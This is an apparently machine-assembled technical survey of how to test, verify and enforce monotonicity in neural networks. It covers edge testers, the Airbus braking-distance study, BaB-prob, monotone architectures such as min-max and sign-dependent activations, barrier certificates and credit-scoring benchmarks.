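The goal of monotonicity testing is to determine how far a function is from being monotone, using as few evaluations as possible. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) studies the classic version, in which each of n features takes k values. The distance to monotonicity is the smallest share of inputs whose outputs must change to make the function monotone. A tester must accept a monotone function with probability at least 2/3, and must reject a function whose distance exceeds ε with probability at least 2/3. If the distance is positive but below ε, either answer is allowed.

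The standard method for yes-or-no features (k = 2) is the edge tester. It draws a random pair of inputs that differ in one feature, and rejects if the outputs are in the wrong order. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri prove that a number of evaluations proportional to n/ε is enough:

1. There are 2ⁿ inputs and n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ in one feature.
2. If the distance is more than ε, at least ½·ε·2ⁿ of those pairs violate monotonicity. This is the hard part of the proof.
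3. A random pair of this kind is therefore a violation with probability at least ε/n.

With 20 features and ε = 1%, at least 1 in 2,000 pairs violates monotonicity, so testing about 6,000 random pairs finds a violation with 95% probability. The test would suit the malware detectors described earlier, whose features record whether something is present in a file, except that it draws all combinations of features equally often, and almost none of them resemble a real program.

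The distance differs from the share of violating pairs. To repair a function, we have to change at least one output in every violating pair, so one badly wrong input can create many violating pairs but add little to the distance. Conversely, a small share of violating pairs can involve many different inputs. In the example network f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.8), 16% of ordered pairs violate monotonicity under the uniform prior. The distance is 40%, because we can leave the outputs unchanged on at most 60% of the domain, for example from 0 to 0.6.

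The gap can be much wider. Here are the outputs of two functions of one feature with 1,000 values, in order of increasing input.

| Outputs | Distance | Violations among all ordered pairs | Violations among neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, …, 1000, 999 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 501, …, 1000, 1, …, 500 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Random ordered pairs would probably miss the violations in the top row, and neighbouring pairs would probably miss those in the bottom row. For features with many values, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri therefore compare inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps apart in one feature. This raises the number of evaluations to the order of n·log(k)/ε, and they later proved that no tester can do better.

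With a single feature, the share of violating pairs is at most twice the distance. If changing the outputs at a share ε of the inputs makes the function monotone, every violating pair contains one of those inputs, and a random pair does so with probability at most 2ε. The share of violating pairs does not give a useful upper limit on the distance. As the top row of the table shows, a function can have a monotonicity probability of 99.9% and still need changes to half its outputs.

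These bounds give every input equal weight. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) extends them to any prior with independent features. The number of evaluations depends on how quickly a binary search can locate a typical value of each feature, so a feature that has the same value for most people adds few evaluations. For arbitrary priors, the paper cites a proof that the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ. This limit does not apply to estimating the share of violating pairs, provided the engineer can draw the pairs.

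### Testers for continuous inputs

The closest result to neural networks concerns functions on a continuous box. In *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing*, Ferreira Pinto (2024) assumes only that the function is M-Lipschitz, meaning that two outputs differ by at most M times the distance between their inputs. Every ReLU network satisfies this for some M. The distance to monotonicity here is the root mean square difference between f and the closest monotone function, so it also reflects the size of the violations. For the example network, the closest monotone function stays level at 0.5 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.9, and the distance is about 0.037.

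The tester works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x in the box.
2. Draw a probability q at random from 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to roughly 1/(4n).
3. Select each feature independently with probability q.
4. Compute the slope of f at x when all the selected features rise together, and reject if it is negative.

With a large q, the tester selects many features, so positive slopes in some may offset a negative slope in another, but with a small q it may select none of the features that violate monotonicity. Using both large and small values of q covers both cases.

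Ferreira Pinto proves that about √n·M²/ε² slopes are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This number grows with the square root of the number of features, n, whereas an earlier tester for the same kind of function needed a number proportional to n. The proof uses a new inequality in which the squared distance from monotonicity is at most a constant times the average squared size of the negative slopes. A function far from monotone must therefore have many negative slopes, or steep ones, which can be found by checking random points.

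The paper is purely mathematical and includes no trained networks. Applying the tester to one would be simple, because standard software can compute such slopes with about as much computation as running the network. The obstacle is that the bound depends on M squared, so for a network with steep pieces, the guarantee may require far more slopes than anyone needs in practice.

### Bounds for an aircraft's braking distance

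*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022), a study from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, gives guaranteed bounds on how often an industrial network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance violates monotonicity. The estimated distance should not fall when the brakes get worse. Ducoffe and colleagues expanded the study in a 2024 journal article.

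According to Vidot's thesis, the network has 15 inputs, 13 of them discrete, and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLU units. Each of the four brakes can be, from least to most deteriorated, normal, altered, on emergency power, burst or released. The inputs encode how many brakes are in each mode and how they divide between left and right, which distinguishes 225 brake states. In 10,800 ordered pairs of these states, the second is worse than the first.

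The method divides the space of pairs into cells. In the first round, each of the 10,800 pairs of brake states is one cell, and the other inputs can take any values as long as both runs share them. For every cell, a mixed integer program with two copies of the network answers up to two questions:

- Does any pair in the cell violate monotonicity? If not, the network is monotone throughout the cell.
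- If so, does any pair in the cell satisfy it? If not, the network violates monotonicity throughout the cell.

A cell that contains both violating and non-violating pairs is mixed, and the next round divides it further. The cells that contain only violations give a lower bound on the share of the space where monotonicity fails, and adding the mixed cells gives an upper bound. The second round separated the values of the remaining discrete inputs, and later rounds divided the ranges of the two continuous inputs.

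| Round | Cells in the full grid | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

All five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop because the method only returns to mixed cells. The percentages in the table imply that it examined fewer than a million cells in total, about 1% of the final grid.

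Vidot calls the result the "Non-Monotonic Space Coverage". It also bounds the monotonicity probability. If we pick one of the 10,800 pairs of brake states at random and draw the other inputs once, uniformly, for both states, the two predictions are in the right order with a probability between 98.39% and 98.61%. Every cell is a box, so we don't need to integrate over slanted polytopes.

The prior behind this figure is far from ordinary use, in which nearly all aircraft land with four normal brakes. A pair of states with several burst tyres counts as much as a pair in which one brake is slightly altered. The study does not measure how large the violations are. Vidot's next step is to do so by integrating the difference between the two predictions over the cells with violations.

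Sampling could have produced the percentage much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.5 million random pairs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within 0.11 percentage points at 95% confidence, which matches the width of the final interval. A network this small can process that many pairs in seconds.

The ten-hour analysis produced a map of the network's faults. Vidot argues that a network with known faults may still be certifiable if a conventional function takes over wherever the network is unreliable, which requires engineers to know where the faults are. However, the map shows pairs of inputs, while an aircraft on approach has only one input. Each brake state belongs to 96 of the 10,800 pairs on average, so the 1.61% of pairs could involve nearly every input or only a few. The published figures therefore don't show how often the conventional function would have to take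 over.

### Splitting units to bound a probability

For larger networks, solving a mixed integer program in every cell takes too long. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) combines two faster steps to decide whether P(f(X) > 0) is at least a given threshold, where X is a random input. It first bounds the network below and above by linear functions. The probability that the lower function is positive is a lower bound on P(f(X) > 0), and the probability that the upper function is positive is an upper bound. If the threshold lies between these bounds, the method picks a hidden unit and repeats the calculation separately for its active and inactive states.

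A simple example is f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2, with x uniform between 0 and 1. ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5 and at most 0.5x, so f is positive when x > 0.7 and can be positive only when x > 0.4. The probability that f is positive is therefore between 30% and 60%. These bounds show that the probability is above 25%, but not whether it is above 50%. To decide that, the method considers the ReLU's inactive and active cases separately. f is −0.2 in the inactive case and x − 0.7 in the active case, so the probability is exactly 30%.

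For ReLU networks, Wang and Tsiotras prove that the process always ends with the right answer, because the bounds are exact once it has split every unit. They compared it with three other methods. A method based on semidefinite programming ran out of memory or time, so the table below leaves it out. PROVEN computes the linear bounds once, without splitting. PV, the branch-and-bound method by Boetius and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, divides the input space instead of the units. The table shows the share of problems each method solved within two minutes, with average times in brackets. The BaB-prob figures are for the simpler of its two versions, which splits the units layer by layer.

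| Network | Inputs | BaB-prob | PV | PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 100% (6 s) | 23% (92 s) | 23% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 57% (65 s) | 7% (112 s) | 7% |
| Language model safety benchmark | 30 | 99% (3 s) | 42% (74 s) | 35% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 48% (64 s) | 92% (15 s) | 10% |

Dividing the input space works well for a few inputs, but the number of pieces grows quickly with each added input. PV would probably be the better choice for a credit model with four features, and BaB-prob for an image-based detector.

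The experiments concern robustness to random noise, not monotonicity. But the method could handle monotonicity through two copies of the network, with f(x) − f(x′) as the output and the violation rate as the probability that it is positive. The inputs must be ordered pairs, and for independent features the network can do the sorting itself. If u and v are two independent draws of a feature, then

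min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v) and max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

One extra ReLU unit per feature therefore turns independent draws into an ordered pair, which gives the problem exactly the form that BaB-prob handles. The bounds might be loose at first, because enclosing each copy separately discards the relationship between the two runs. SABRE's difference-tracking could help.

A more basic objection is that Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case in their experiments by random sampling, because computing it exactly took too long in many dimensions. Their answers therefore also come with a confidence level, which was above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Running the network directly on random inputs gives the same kind of guarantee and is much simpler. If the true probability is 97%, about 11,500 samples can normally confirm with 99.99% confidence that it is above 95%. BaB-prob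 has a clear advantage over sampling only when the probabilities of the cases are easy to compute exactly, as they may be when the network has few inputs.

### Approximating the volume of the violations

Another option is to keep the logical search of weighted model integration and approximate only the volumes. The program ttc by Shaw and colleagues does this for uniform priors. Its error limit is relative to the volume it measures, which suits rare violations. Plain sampling would need about ten billion pairs to estimate a rate of one in 25 million with a relative error of 10%. ttc first finds the overlapping polytopes by logic and then draws points inside them, so it samples even tiny regions.

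The guarantee in the main experiments was loose, however, because Shaw and colleagues allowed an error of up to 80% of the true volume and a 20% chance of exceeding that limit. For the example network, whose true violation rate is 16%, any answer between 3.2% and 28.8% would have been acceptable. The actual errors were much smaller, with a median of about 6% and a maximum of 39% on 142 problems with a known exact answer. Tightening the limit to 10% hardly slowed the program, but the largest error then exceeded the limit.

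Strictly speaking, the guarantee applies to the algorithm but not to the program ttc, which uses a random walk of n steps to sample points from a polytope in n dimensions. The theory requires about 10¹⁰·n² steps for the points to be nearly independent.

The test problems were artificial combinations of up to 42 cubes, simplices and similar shapes in 6 to 34 dimensions, and included no neural networks. A network's formula contains equations for the hidden units and the outputs, so its solutions have zero volume in the space of all variables. Shaw and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The program would have to eliminate the hidden variables from each polytope before measuring it. There might still be too many polytopes, since two copies of even the 16-unit income classifier can create up to 6.3 million regions.

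## Networks that are monotone by construction

An engineer who can choose the network can avoid searching for violating pairs by using a design that is monotone for any choice of weights. It is hard to do this without excluding monotone functions that the network should be able to learn.

### Non-negative weights

In the simplest design, every weight is zero or positive and every activation function is non-decreasing. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves layer by layer that the output of such a network never falls when an input rises. If an input rises, every weighted sum in the first layer rises or stays level, because no weight is negative. The activation functions are non-decreasing, so no unit's output falls. The same argument applies to each later layer, which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The constants added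 to the weighted sums can have any sign.

Ordinary training would soon make some weights negative. The usual remedy is to train an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight.

In the running example, f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.8), the weight −2 makes f fall between 0.6 and 0.8. If we replace it with 2, the slopes of the three pieces become 1, 3 and 5. The network is now monotone, but its slope can only increase as x increases.

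ReLU networks with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and adding or composing non-decreasing convex functions gives another convex function. A score that rises with income and then levels off is not convex, so no network of this kind can learn it, regardless of size.

For example, let the target be min(x, 0.5) on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises to 0.5 and stays there. The value of a convex function at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends. If the network is within e of the target everywhere, then

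0.5 − e ≤ ½·(e + 0.5 + e), so e ≥ 0.125.

The straight line 0.125 + 0.5x already achieves this error, so extra units don't help.

In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan observed the same problem in training. When the true relation was a logarithm, the curves learned with ReLU had about seven times the error of those learned with tanh, an S-shaped activation. The ReLU curves still had a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm, which could easily be mistaken for a good fit.

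Sometimes convexity is welcome. *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026) uses networks that are both convex and monotone to model elastic materials.

### Bounded activations

The oldest way to avoid the convexity limit is to use an activation that levels off on both sides, such as the sigmoid. A four-layer network with non-negative weights and enough units can then approximate any monotone function.

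These networks are hard to train, as Sartor and colleagues explain. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so without negative weights they cannot cancel each other out. Suppose a unit in the second layer adds up 128 outputs of about 0.5, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1. The sum is about 6.4, where the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.0017, roughly 150 times smaller than at zero. Training relies on these slopes to adjust the weights, so it makes little progress.

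The output is also bounded, so it flattens out for inputs far beyond the training data. This matters little if the domain is a fixed box, but more if the network has to extrapolate a trend.

### Minimum-and-maximum networks

A minimum-and-maximum network, which Sill introduced in 1997, computes linear functions with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. It then takes the minimum within each group and the maximum across groups, without using activation functions. The reverse order also works. Minimums and maximums both preserve monotonicity, and with enough linear functions the network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box.

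The earlier variant of the running example that stays level between 0.6 and 0.8 needs only three linear functions:

max(min(x, 0.6), x − 0.2).

The weakness is again in training. A single linear function determines the output for any given input, so training on that input adjusts only that function. Functions that are never selected never change. Igel addressed this in 2024 by replacing the minimum and maximum with smooth versions.

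### Mixed activations

According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) kept ReLU but combined it with other activations. One is the reflected ReLU, −ReLU(−x), which equals x for negative inputs and zero for positive ones. It never decreases, but it is flat on the right, whereas ReLU is flat on the left. One unit can now represent the target min(x, 0.5), which equals 0.5 plus the reflected ReLU of x − 0.5.

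This design divides each layer's units among ReLU, reflected ReLU and a bounded activation, in proportions the engineer has to choose in advance.

### The construction of Sartor and colleagues

Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. A network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, as closely as required, if its activations level off on alternating sides. ReLU, reflected ReLU and ReLU again will do. To see why, number the points in order of increasing output:

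1. For any two points, the one with the higher output must be larger in at least one feature, because the function is monotone. A first-layer unit can therefore separate the two.
2. For each point, a second-layer unit combines these separations to mark a region that contains the point but none with a higher number.
3. For each point, a third-layer unit combines the regions to mark that point and all those with higher numbers.
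4. The output layer adds the increase from one point to the next whenever the corresponding unit is on. These increases are never negative, so neither are the weights, and at each point they add up to the right output.

Matching the function on a fine grid is enough to approximate it everywhere, because between two neighbouring grid corners, a below b, the function and the network both lie between their shared values at a and b. But the construction can use one first-layer unit for every pair of points, or about 500,000 units for 1,000 points, so the theorem doesn't show that small networks suffice.

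Two layers whose weights are all zero or negative are also monotone together, because each layer reverses the order and the second reversal undoes the first. With ReLU between them, they act like non-negative layers with a reflected ReLU. For example, min(x, 0.5) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) uses only the weight −1. Four layers of this kind can approximate any monotone function, whereas ReLU layers with non-negative weights are limited to convex ones.

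However, these networks can fail to train if the initial constants are badly chosen, because whole layers may output zero. The final design therefore leaves the weights unrestricted and uses the sign of each weight to choose the activation. A positive weight w contributes w·ReLU(x), and a negative one contributes w·ReLU(−x). Both terms are non-decreasing in x. The researchers used the standard initial settings of PyTorch, a common software library.

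They compared the design with other monotone models on five datasets. Higher is better for the three accuracy figures, and lower for the two errors.

| Dataset | Sigmoid, non-negative weights | Minimum and maximum | Mixed activations | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults | 65.2% | 64.9% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| Heart disease | 89% | 75% | 89% | 94% |
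| Blog comments, error | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Fuel economy, error | 10.31 | 10.14 | 8.37 | 7.34 |

The new design was best or tied for best on every dataset, but its lead was large only for heart disease. On fuel economy, another recent monotone network came within 0.1 of it. The plain sigmoid network did well on the first two datasets despite its training problems.

### Leaving some features free

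In most applications only some features have a known direction. The standard solution is to treat the features differently in the first layer only:

- If the output should rise with a feature, its weights are |v|.
- If the output should fall with it, its weights are −|v|.
- If the feature is free, its weights are v, with either sign.

All later layers have non-negative weights. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses this method to learn the internal energy of a fluid particle, which should rise with entropy and fall with volume.

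The polyconvexity paper notes that a ReLU network with negative weights only in its first layer is convex in all its inputs, including the free features. A credit model of this kind could learn that the youngest and oldest borrowers are the riskiest, but not that the middle-aged are. Reflected ReLU units remove this limit too.

### What the guarantee provides

If a network is monotone by construction, its weak monotonicity probability in the constrained features is 1 under every prior, so no integration or sampling is needed to find it.

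The guarantee also holds after retraining, since it doesn't depend on the values of the weights. Tan tested it under dropout, which switches off random units to show how uncertain a prediction is. None of the 200 resulting networks violated monotonicity.

Another benefit is that two runs of the network give the exact range of its outputs over a box of inputs. If every feature is constrained to increase the output, the lowest output is at the corner where all features are lowest, and the highest is at the opposite corner. An ordinary network can reach its extremes anywhere in the box, so finding them takes a solver. If some features are unconstrained, two runs are enough only while those features stay fixed. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026), which constrains selected parts of language models, cites this simpler verification as a benefit of monotonicity.

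### Certificates for systems with thousands of states

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use corner checks to prove that large monotone systems stay safe. A system is monotone if raising any part of its current state or input never lowers any part of its next state. In a traffic model, for example, more cars on one stretch of road now never lead to fewer cars elsewhere a moment later.

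The proof relies on a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most some threshold δ on all starting states and above δ on all unsafe ones. The system must never move from a state where B is at most δ to one where B is above δ, so it can never reach an unsafe state from a starting state.

If B is monotone too, the engineer can divide the states into box-shaped cells and check only two corners of each. In the simplest version, without outside inputs, the test is that if B is at most δ at a cell's lower corner, it must also be at most δ one step after the upper corner. Suppose a state x in the cell has B(x) ≤ δ. The lower corner is below x, so B is at most δ there as well, and by the test it is at most δ one step after the upper corner. The upper corner is above x, so its next state is above the next state of x. B is therefore at most δ at the next state of x too.

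Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system always has a monotone certificate if every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Under that condition, restricting B to monotone functions doesn't prevent any safe monotone system from being certified.

A Max-Monotone Network, a variant of the minimum-and-maximum design, represents B. One branch takes the largest coordinate of the state, and the others take the maximum of several linear functions with non-negative weights. Each branch passes its result through a small monotone network with one input, and the full network outputs the minimum over branches.

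The largest test used a network of oscillators with 13,659 states, based on a model of a power grid. The system was unsafe if any oscillator exceeded a limit. The method found a certificate and a controller in 787 seconds, using 13,666 samples from a simulator. An earlier method that covers the state space with a dense grid would have needed at least on the order of 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples.

The Max-Monotone Network found certificates in about nine minutes for a traffic network with 1,000 states and in about one minute for a population model with 2,000. A network with plain non-negative weights and a classical minimum-and-maximum network of similar size found none within 12 hours.

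The proof requires the system to be monotone, which the method assumes but doesn't check. Training may also fail to find a certificate even when the system is safe. A small system can still need many cells, and one traffic example with two states needed 103,000.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the whole system is monotone. It certifies each monotone part separately and combines the certificates. The method could cover a predator-prey system, where an increase in prey raises the number of predators, which in turn reduces the prey.

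### Penalties during training

The alternative is to keep the architecture unchanged and penalise slopes with the wrong sign during training. This works with any network and is easy to add to existing code. But the penalty applies only at the points where it is evaluated, and training may leave some violations in place if they allow a better fit.

Tan compared the two approaches on synthetic histories of borrowers' exposure, such as how much of a credit limit they used each month. Networks trained with a penalty violated monotonicity on 34.5% to 35.6% of test pairs, only slightly less than the roughly 40% for networks trained without one. Networks that were monotone by construction had no violations in 128,724 pairs. A heavier penalty would have reduced the violations, and probably accuracy too, but Tan reports only one penalty setting.

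A penalty guarantees monotonicity only when combined with a proof, as in the certified training of Liu and colleagues. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, simplify the proof by restricting the network. Their credit score is a sum of curves, one per feature, each learned by a small network. To check a feature, they evaluate the slope of its curve at evenly spaced points and increase the penalty until no violation remains. This is reliable if the curves are smooth enough not to dip between the points.

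Their penalty also covers a requirement that non-negative weights don't enforce. A payment more than six months late should hurt the score more than one less than six months late. These are two separate features, and a network can be monotone in both while giving the shorter delay the larger effect. As printed, their algorithm stops when either kind of violation is gone, although the text makes clear that both should be.

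### What the constraint costs

The benchmarks of Sartor and colleagues, like those of Liu and colleagues, compare only monotone models, so they don't show how the monotonicity requirement affects predictive performance. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measures this effect for gradient-boosted trees, the main competitor of neural networks in credit scoring. Koklev trained models with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries.

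The table shows the average relative loss on two measures. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
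| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Koklev attributes the large loss in AUC on the Polish data to the large number of constraints relative to the number of companies. Another possibility is that some of the 41 directions are wrong. When Koklev reversed all the constraints, the loss grew about a hundredfold on Give Me Some Credit, to 21.2%, but only 1.6-fold on the Polish data. If the original directions had been right, reversing them should have increased the loss much more.

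For neural networks, Tan found that the constraint caused almost no loss in AUC. Across five settings, the constrained network's AUC was between 0.0004 lower and 0.0023 higher than that of the better of two unconstrained networks. This is close to a best case, because the synthetic outcomes did depend monotonically on the inputs. Tan also argues that an unconstrained network is the wrong comparison for a lender whose existing model is monotone. Many lenders summarise a borrower's history in averages, maximums and counts, and feed these into constrained trees.

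The constraint may also require a larger network. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) considers networks that turn each input into a list of learned features, with similar inputs getting similar lists. It proves that, under certain conditions, a monotone network can preserve the same groups of similar inputs by adding one feature for each non-monotone one. The number of features therefore at most doubles, and if four of ten are non-monotone, 14 are enough.

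### When a constraint improves generalisation

A correct constraint can improve predictions on new data by preventing the model from fitting noise. This should help most when data are scarce. The evidence for this in Koklev's benchmark is weak. One library did 0.5% better with constraints on the small German dataset, but with only 300 test cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

The benefit is clearer outside the range of the training data. When Tan multiplied all exposures by up to eight, the constrained network's AUC fell from 0.854 to 0.815, while those of the two unconstrained networks fell to 0.800 and 0.736.

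A constraint can also correct a bias in the data, but ordinary tests may not show this. Chen and Ye point out that default rates in credit data don't always rise with the number of late payments. One reason may be that lenders pass bad accounts to collection agencies, which press borrowers to pay. As with the asthma patients, a model that ignores such a pattern looks less accurate on data from the same source, so tests on that data can overstate how much accuracy a constraint loses.

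A constraint is harmful if the true relation isn't monotone. Koklev recommends leaving features such as age unconstrained, since risk may be high for both young and old borrowers.

### When checking is still needed

Many networks are already in use, and replacing one may mean repeating an expensive approval process. The owner can look for violations of monotonicity with a solver or estimate how common they are by sampling, then decide whether a replacement is worthwhile.

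A buyer may receive a network from a supplier who says it is monotone. If the supplier used non-negative weights and discloses them, the buyer only has to check their signs, which takes a fraction of a second even for a large network. If the weights are secret, the buyer can only test pairs of inputs.

A network that is monotone by construction can be part of a non-monotone system. Suppose a lender's software records a missing income as 999,999. Applicants who leave the field blank are then scored as if they earned that much, and those who fill it in lose points. A monotonicity check should therefore also cover the steps before and after the network.

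Finally, some relations hold for most inputs but not all. Houses usually sell for more the closer they are to a railway station, but a house right beside the tracks may be worth less than one a few streets away. A network constrained to be monotone in distance would have to misprice one of the two houses. An engineer could instead leave distance unconstrained and require a monotonicity probability of, say, at least 90%. A result of 60% would suggest that the network had learned the relation badly, while 100% would mean that it had missed the effect of the tracks.
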